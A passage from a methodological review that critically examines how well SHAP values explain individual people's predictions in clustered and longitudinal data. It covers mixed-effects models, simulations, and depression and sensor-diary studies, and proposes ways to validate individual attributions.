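LMMNN predicted almost as well as MC-GMENN, but its error in estimating the variance was more than three times as large. A model can therefore predict well and still misestimate how much people differ. The comparison was unfavorable to ARMED, which Nguyen and colleagues had tested with no more than 20 clusters. Tschalzev and colleagues found that ARMED's variance estimates stayed too close to its initial assumption of 0.01.

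A similar error in the variance of random slopes would increase shrinkage and could reverse the sign of an attribution. If the model assumed a variance of 0.01 instead of the true 0.25, Carla's attribution for an eight-hour night would still average +0.80 after 56 days, when the correct value is −0.6. However, the simulations by Tschalzev and colleagues had only random intercepts and measured the variance across clusters. They did not test any cluster's attributions.

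### Explaining clustered data with a local mixed model

*A Model-Agnostic Approach for Explaining the Predictions on Clustered Data* (Zhou, Sun and Chen, 2019) proposes an alternative to methods that treat every observation as independent. To explain one prediction, the method creates imaginary people by changing the features that describe the person, then creates several observations for each by removing other features at random. For film ratings, it created 25 imaginary people with 400 observations each. The method runs the original model on all 10,000 observations and fits a linear mixed model with random intercepts to the results. The features with the largest coefficients become the explanation.

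Zhou and colleagues tested the explanations against a known answer only when the original model was linear. They compared the five most important features in each explanation with the five most important in the linear model. For film ratings, about 3.3 of the five matched on average, compared with 1.7 for LIME. For the length of patients' stays in intensive care, the averages were 2.7 and 1.8. A simple method that repeatedly removed the most influential feature scored between the two, with 2.8 matches for films and 2.3 for patients.

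The linear model had the same five most important features for everyone, so this test could not show whether the method detects differences between people. It could also penalise a correct individual explanation, because a diagnostic code (the hospital data had 2,952 possible codes) can be important for patients in general but contribute nothing to the prediction for someone who does not have it.

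For a deep network, Zhou and colleagues checked only whether the local model's predictions were similar to the network's. The local model came closer than LIME in three of four comparisons, and LIME was slightly closer in the fourth. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because in one of their tests on the linear hospital model, the local model reproduced the predictions almost perfectly but only about four of its ten features matched.

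The random intercepts in this method are also estimated for the imaginary people, so they help the local model fit the artificial data but do not describe how a real patient differs from others. The method does not estimate random slopes, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with SHAP.

### False importance for stable characteristics

Tests of decision trees suggest caution with characteristics that stay the same for each person, such as age or diagnosis. *Tree-based machine learning methods for multilevel data* presents simulations of two ordinary tree methods and four that include random effects, varying the number and size of clusters and the share of the outcome's variance between them. All six methods tended to select cluster-level predictors that had no real effect, especially when clusters differed strongly. Henninger, in *Rethinking the measurement and analysis of multilevel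 and longitudinal data*, reports that these errors also distorted the predicted effects of individual predictors and made irrelevant ones look important.

The reason is easiest to see in a method that ignores clusters. Suppose 38 people each keep a diary for 56 days, and half the variance in mood is between people. We toss a coin once for each person and record the result in every row of their diary. A standard test that treated the 2,128 rows as independent would find a significant relationship between the coin toss and mood about 71% of the time, because it would treat 38 coin tosses as 2,128. Adding random effects should reduce this problem, but it did not prevent it in Henninger's simulations.

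Including the cluster identifier as an input can cause the opposite error. Sönning (2026), in *Issues in random-forest modeling*, reviewed 125 random-forest models in corpus linguistics. Of these, 112 used grouped data, and many included the speaker, text or word as a predictor. Sönning shows that this makes real cluster-level predictors less useful to the model, because the identifier contains the same information. In a diary study, a participant identifier could similarly reduce the importance attributed to age or diagnosis.

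These results concern trees and average importance, but a flexible neural network could make similar mistakes. Holding the person's stable characteristics fixed in the background data removes the attributions to those characteristics, but a false interaction between age and sleep would still change the person's slope for sleep, and therefore the attribution to sleep.

### A test of individual SHAP values

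None of these experiments compares a person's SHAP values from a neural network with that person's true random slopes. Researchers could make this comparison by simulating 40 people with diaries of 7, 14, 56 or 112 days and giving each person a known slope for sleep. Other inputs would have the same effect on everyone or no effect. The researchers would then fit networks with personal parameters on the raw inputs, in the last hidden layer or throughout, and fit a linear mixed model to the same data for comparison.

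With few enough inputs, they could calculate exact interventional SHAP values for both the fitted network $\hat f$ and the true function $f_0$, using the same background and holding the person fixed. For person $i$ and input $k$, the error of the value reported by the software, $\hat\phi_{ik}$, has two parts:

$$\hat\phi_{ik}-\phi_{ik}(f_0)=\bigl[\hat\phi_{ik}-\phi_{ik}(\hat f)\bigr]+\bigl[\phi_{ik}(\hat f)-\phi_{ik}(f_0)\bigr]$$

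The first bracket is the approximation error, which would be zero for an exact calculation. The second is the error from the network having learned the wrong function for that person. Reporting them separately would show whether better SHAP software or more data would help.

The researchers should compare people at the same amount of sleep instead of pooling all their days. Suppose the true slopes have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model gives everybody the shared slope of 0.5. Its attributions to sleep contain no information about individual differences. Across all days, they would still correlate at 0.71 with the true attributions, because both depend on how far the night's sleep is from the baseline. At a fixed eight hours of sleep, the model's attributions would be identical for everyone, which would reveal the problem.

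The reliability formula provides a target for the comparison between people. With the noise and sleep variation from Carla's example, a linear model given the shared part would produce attributions that correlate with the true ones at about 0.55 after 7 days, 0.88 after 56 and 0.94 after 112. The researchers should also report the percentage of attributions with the wrong sign, the average error for people with unusual slopes, and how often the 95% intervals contain the true attribution.

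In some of the simulated datasets, everyone should have the same slope, so that any difference between people's attributions for the same night is false. Others should include correlated inputs and irrelevant stable characteristics. Testing four diary lengths and three placements of the personal parameters, with 100 datasets for each combination, would require fitting 1,200 small networks, or 6,000 if each were trained with five seeds. To make the inputs more realistic, the researchers could use real people's records of sleep and exercise and simulate only their moods.

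## Field studies: individual SHAP values in health and psychology

None of the studies in this section combines a neural network, random slopes and SHAP values for individual people. Several research groups instead fitted a separate model to each person. Such a model has no shared part that the analyst could explain by mistake, and it doesn't need a participant identifier. But there is also no shrinkage toward the average, so someone with few observations gets a noisy slope.

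### Choosing a treatment from SHAP values

In *Personalized machine learning guided intervention for optimizing lifestyle behaviors in depression*, Nan, Purpura and colleagues (2026) used SHAP values to decide which part of a person's life a health coach should try to change. They recruited 50 adults in San Diego with mild-to-moderate depression, defined as a score of 5 to 17 out of 27 on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Participants wore a smartwatch that recorded heart rate and steps, and rated their mood and habits on a phone up to four times a day until they had 60 sets of ratings, which took two to four weeks. Four participants completed only about 19 sets but still received a model.

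Nan and colleagues trained models without random slopes on each participant's data separately and kept the best-fitting model for each person. The article refers readers to its supplement and earlier papers for the choice of algorithms, so its text does not show whether any of the 50 final models was a neural network.

A coach then looked at the ten features with the largest SHAP values and chose one of four areas to work on: sleep, exercise, diet or social connection. If the top ten covered several areas, the coach also considered how many features came from each, how strongly those features correlated with mood on their own, whether the participant was dissatisfied with that part of life, and whether change was practical. For example, someone with fixed working hours might get a different plan even if sleep ranked first. The two coaches were medical students with eight hours of training.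 They spoke to each participant by video for about 20 minutes a week for six weeks.

Forty participants completed the coaching, 17 on social connection, 13 on exercise, five on sleep and five on diet. Their PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 3.5 points, or 0.89 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 standard deviations among all 50 participants. Twenty-two of the 40 finished with a score below 5, which Nan and colleagues count as remission, although people could enter the trial with a score of exactly 5. Clinician-rated depression, anxiety, quality of life and three of four cognitive measures also improved. Twelve weeks after the coaching ended, 22 completers still provided scores, which were on average 0.52 standard deviations below their starting point.

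Nan and colleagues warn that the SHAP values reflect "associations but not causal relationships or inherent modifiability". They also say that the trial's main limitation is the lack of a randomised control group, and that they cannot establish an effect of the intervention without one.

### Why improvement does not validate the explanation

People often join a depression trial when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better some weeks later without treatment. In this trial, PHQ-9 scores had already fallen significantly by the end of the monitoring phase, before any coaching. They fell further during the coaching, but participants also received weekly attention from a sympathetic person in that phase.

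The ten participants who did not complete the coaching showed no average change, but this is weak evidence for Nan and colleagues' conclusion that there was no spontaneous remission. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.85 standard deviations to a worsening of 0.83, so these participants may have improved nearly as much as the completers. They also dropped out because they were short of time, which may have affected their mood.

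Even proof that the coaching worked would not show that SHAP had picked the right area for each person. Earlier trials found that exercise, better sleep, changes in diet and more social contact each help people with depression on average. Participants might therefore have improved just as much if the coach had drawn the area from a hat. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need different comparison groups:

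| Comparison group | What a better result in the SHAP group would show |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | Monitoring and coaching help |
| Same coaching, area chosen at random | Choosing the area individually helps |
| Same coaching, area chosen by a coach without SHAP values | SHAP values improve on the coach's own judgement |

The differences in the last two rows would probably be small. A trial needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If a random choice among four areas matches the SHAP-based choice a quarter of the time, a true benefit of 0.2 produces a difference of only 0.15 between the groups, and the trial needs about 700 people per group.

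The daily ratings during the coaching phase offer some evidence about the individual choices. On average, participants' habits improved in the area the coach targeted but not in the others. Participants whose targeted area improved faster also improved faster in mood (standardised coefficient 0.4), while changes in the other areas did not predict mood. Nan and colleagues take this as a sign that personal targeting matters.

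However, the coaches had chosen each target because it was associated with that participant's mood during monitoring. If the same association continued, mood and target would improve together even if the target had no effect on mood. The result therefore suggests that the associations were fairly stable, but it does not show the direction of causation. Nan and colleagues also found no relationship between these daily measures and the changes in PHQ-9 scores or the other clinical outcomes.

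Reverse causation is especially plausible for social connection, the most common target. Suppose Jonas sees friends when he is in a good mood. His mood has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each extra point of mood adds half an hour of company, and random variation unrelated to mood, with a standard deviation of one hour, also affects his hours of company. A linear model that predicts his mood from his company then has a slope of one point per hour. On a day with two more hours of company than usual, the SHAP value is +2, which is faithful to the model. But if a coach persuaded Jonas to spend two more hours with friends, his mood would not change.

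The opposite error can also occur. If Jonas never exercised during the monitoring phase, exercise would get an attribution of zero every day, although taking it up might help him more than anything else. Coaches often want to introduce a new habit, but a ranking by SHAP values favours habits that already vary.

The ranking also depends on what the app records. Nan and colleagues suggest that social connection and exercise may have been the most common targets because the app recorded more variables that participants could act on in those areas. An area with more variables has more chances to appear in the top ten, and the coaches considered how many places each area held. But correlated variables can split the credit, which lowers their ranks. Treating each area as a single player in the SHAP calculation would solve both problems.

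It is also unclear how much the features helped to predict mood. Nan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 75%, so predictions missed the actual rating by an average of 25% of its value. If someone's ratings alternated between 4 and 6, a model that always predicted 5 would score 79% without using any features. The article does not compare its models with such a baseline. Nan and colleagues stopped at 60 sets of ratings because 120 sets had not significantly improved accuracy in earlier work, but the order of the features can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off.

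After the trial, Nan and colleagues tested whether software could replace the coach in choosing the area. A simple scoring formula matched the coach's choice for 35 of the 40 participants, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it for 37. The formula matched 38 after they adjusted it to fit the coaches' choices, but they point out that this version is overfitted. The choice is evidently easy to automate, but matching a coach's choice doesn't show that the coach chose well.

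A researcher could test one person's attribution for an activity by randomising whether that person does it each day. Suppose a walk raises Jonas's mood by one point and the unexplained variation in his mood has a standard deviation of 2. If he tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to walk, he would need about 125 days for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Combining such experiments from many people in a model with random slopes would reduce the number of days each person needs. Because the activity was randomised, the slopes would estimate causal effects, and researchers could compare them with attributions based on ordinary diary data.

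### A year of sensor data from each person

It is worth checking that a personal model's inputs improve predictions for that person before explaining the model. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*. They followed 15 adults in Germany with recurrent major depression for up to a year. Every evening, participants rated two core symptoms from 0 to 10, for a total of 0 to 20. Their phones and smartwatches collected data on movement, sleep, heart rate variability, calls, app use and voice.

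Eleven participants provided at least 90 days of usable ratings. For each of them, Schreynemackers and colleagues trained an elastic net (a linear model) and a random forest on that person's data alone. They did not use random slopes or predict symptoms with a neural network. Each model was trained on at least 60 days and then predicted up to 30 later days. The baseline always predicted the person's average score from the training period.

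Each type of model significantly outperformed the baseline for eight of the 11 participants, or 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 90%. They were not the same eight people, and nine participants benefited from at least one type. The table gives the reduction in average error, in points on the 20-point scale, with a dash where there was no significant improvement:

| Participant | Elastic net | Random forest |
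|---|---|---|
| I | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| F | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| K | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | – |
| J | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| O | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| M | – | 0.24 |
| H and N | – | – |

Most of the gains were very small, and only two participants gained more than half a point. Schreynemackers and colleagues originally planned to explain a model only if it accounted for at least 30% of the variance and had an average error below one point. No participant's model met both conditions, so they replaced these conditions with the comparison against the baseline. They acknowledge that beating the baseline does not make a model accurate enough for clinical use.

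Some of the gains may come from the calendar variables rather than the sensors, because the models also received the day of the week, the month and the time since the study began. If someone's symptoms gradually improve over the year, a model given the date can beat a constant prediction without any information about behaviour. A random forest can do this by predicting the symptom level of the most recent weeks. The largest gains, those of participant I, occurred where the constant baseline performed especially badly, as it would after a lasting change in symptoms. Comparing the models with a baseline that used only the calendar variables would show how much the sensors added.

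Schreynemackers and colleagues had planned to use KernelSHAP but replaced it with permutation importance for groups of features. They shuffled all the features in one group, such as heart rate variability, in blocks of seven days and measured how much the prediction error increased. They made the change because of computing time and because KernelSHAP assumes independent features, whereas sensor data are correlated. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Psychologists*, by Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2025), uses a simulation to show how such correlations affect SHAP and other methods.

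The replacement solves only part of the problem. Shuffling a whole group preserves the correlations within it but breaks those between groups, so the model still receives combinations that may never occur, such as the movement of an active week with the heart rate of a week in bed. Unlike SHAP, permutation importance compares predictions with actual symptoms, so it can reveal when a model relies on a feature that doesn't improve its predictions. But it doesn't show direction and it averages over many days, so a patient can't learn from it whether more phone use went with better or worse symptoms, or why the prediction was high on a particular evening.

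No single group of sensors was most important for every participant. In the linear models, app use contributed most visibly for participant G, and heart rate variability for participants C and I. Indicators of missing data also contributed noticeably for four participants, perhaps because people stop wearing a watch or answering questions when they feel worse. These indicators may be useful for prediction, but getting someone to wear the watch would not treat their depression.

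### Different explanations or different people

Noise alone can make profiles differ between participants, so different profiles are not in themselves evidence that the participants differ. Suppose sleep, exercise, diet and social connection mattered equally to everyone. In a group of 40, noisy estimates from short diaries would still rank each area first for about ten people, and a coach would wrongly see four types of patient.

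*A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the importance of many features varied between students in a smartphone study. The importance scores measure how often and how effectively ensembles of decision trees use each feature. They are not SHAP values and have no sign, and the trees have no random slopes. The paper describes the effect of time spent in one's own dormitory as relatively consistent, yet its importance ranged from 0.011 for one student to 0.109 for another. Without an estimate of the noise, a reader cannot tell whether that tenfold range is large or small.

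Researchers can estimate the noise by dividing each person's data into two periods, training a separate model on each, and explaining both models. If the differences between people are real, a person's two profiles should resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Schreynemackers and colleagues calculated importance for successive 30-day periods, but they trained each model on all the earlier data as well. One person's profiles would therefore be similar partly because the models shared most of their training data.

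### Good predictions without personal slopes

A model can predict accurately without estimating how each person responds to each input. *Personalized Prediction of Momentary Affect with Passive Smartphone Sensing Data*, a 2026 preprint, compares several methods on 23,560 ratings from 308 adults, or about 76 each over 15 days. Two-thirds of the adults had a psychiatric diagnosis. The methods included linear mixed models, boosted trees with random effects, separate models for each person, and pooled models fitted to everyone at once. The preprint's summary does not mention a neural network.

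Subtracting each person's own mean from the data before training greatly improved the pooled models. With this step, an ordinary boosted-tree model without random effects matched or outperformed the personal models and the boosted trees with random effects at predicting mood. But a pooled model contains no parameter for an individual's slope, so its SHAP values cannot show that two people with the same inputs respond differently.

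The best models explained 38% to 49% of the overall variance but only 16% to 26% of the variance within the average person. The overall figure includes differences in how happy people generally are, and predicting those differences does not help to explain one person's good and bad days.

The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a year-long study of 24 young adults in which a hybrid model of mood and stress got most of its predictive power from the participant's identity. Person-specific patterns of behaviour added little. The review also reports a more encouraging result from Balliu and colleagues, who studied 183 people over 40 weeks. Their personal models predicted depressive symptoms up to three weeks ahead and outperformed a population model. These models were elastic nets fitted separately to each participant, without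 neural networks or random slopes.

Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues (2026) published a larger dataset for work on neural networks, *Dataset for "Development and Validation of a Multilevel Deep-Learning Framework"*. It covers 508 people and 6,771 person-days, with 37 features that describe the person and 560 that describe the day. It is unclear from the public description whether the framework has random slopes or uses SHAP. Each person has only about 13 days of data, and there are more than 40 times as many daily features as days. That is too few days to estimate 560 separate slopes for one participant, so a model would have to learn most of the pattern from the whole group and allow only a few personal adjustments.

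### SHAP values from a mixed-effects forest

Zhu, Garin and colleagues (2025) combined SHAP with random effects in *Longitudinal measures of monkey brain structure and activity through adolescence*. They used a mixed-effects random forest, which uses decision trees instead of the shared neural network. They tested the working memory of eight rhesus monkeys repeatedly between the ages of about 3.4 and 6.2 years. In each trial, a monkey had to look where a square had appeared earlier. The model predicted the precision and speed of these eye movements from brain volumes, measures of white matter and the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

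The model included the animal's identity as a random effect. The paper notes that such a model can include random intercepts or slopes but does not specify which this one had. SHAP produced a value for every input at every data point, but the researchers pooled these values over all animals and ages and ranked the inputs by median absolute value. Neural activity and the measures of white matter ranked high, mostly above brain volumes.

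This ranking does not explain any single monkey, because an input that mattered greatly in two animals and not at all in the other six could have a median close to zero. The inputs were also hard to separate, because many changed smoothly as the animals matured. For example, the fitted curves for baseline neural activity and for the scatter of the eye movements had a correlation of −0.997. When measurements and memory tests fell on different dates, the researchers filled in values from fitted growth curves, which would make the inputs even smoother. The ranking may therefore depend heavily on small differences between similar curves.

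### One life history, several models

Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) show SHAP values for the same two individuals under several models in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*. The individuals are simulated, so the true cause of each outcome is known. Coupland and colleagues used statistics from a Danish cohort to generate 100,000 childhoods from birth to age 16, with yearly counts of three kinds of adversity labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic. They defined 12 rules for generating a disease outcome from each childhood, and trained four neural networks, boosted trees and a logistic regression to predict the outcomes. None of the models had random effects, and each was trained on data from many people.

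In one rule, the outcome occurs if someone's first Dynamic event comes before their first Loss event. For a person who met this condition, the models gave large positive SHAP values to both events. For a second person, who had a Loss event but no earlier Dynamic event, the models gave the Loss event a positive value and the absence of earlier Dynamic events several negative values. A reader could work out the rule from these two explanations, although the size of the values differed considerably between models. The boosted trees had the largest values, perhaps partly because SHAP software usually explains such trees on the log-odds scale.

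The explanations were less clear for a more complex rule, in which SES events counteract the effect. One of the neural networks, InceptionTime, predicted this outcome almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.98%. Yet in its explanation for a person with the outcome, every Dynamic event had a negative SHAP value, as if these events had protected the person. For the boosted trees, some Dynamic events had positive values and others had negative ones. Coupland and colleagues count both results as failures, because only the first Dynamic event belongs to the rule.

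This criticism is only partly fair, because a positive value for a later event is not an error. Suppose someone had Dynamic events at the ages of three and five, a Loss event at eight and no SES events. Compared with someone who had no events, the exact SHAP values for the rule are 2/3 for the Loss event and 1/6 for each Dynamic event. The later Dynamic event gets the same credit as the first because it would have been enough without the first.

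The negative values are harder to defend because, under the rule, an additional Dynamic event can never prevent the outcome, so its exact interventional SHAP value cannot be negative. InceptionTime may have learned something different from the rule for rare life histories, or the software may have approximated the SHAP values badly or used a conditional value function. Comparing the reported values with exact ones, for both the network and the rule, would narrow down the cause.

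Coupland and colleagues judged the explanations by eye and discussed only a few individuals, so their results show that an accurate network can have misleading SHAP values, but not how often this happens. Their simulation also made SHAP values easier to interpret causally, because the recorded events fully determined the outcome. In real records, a family's circumstances can cause both the adversity and the disease, so an attribution that matched the fitted model exactly could still suggest the wrong intervention.
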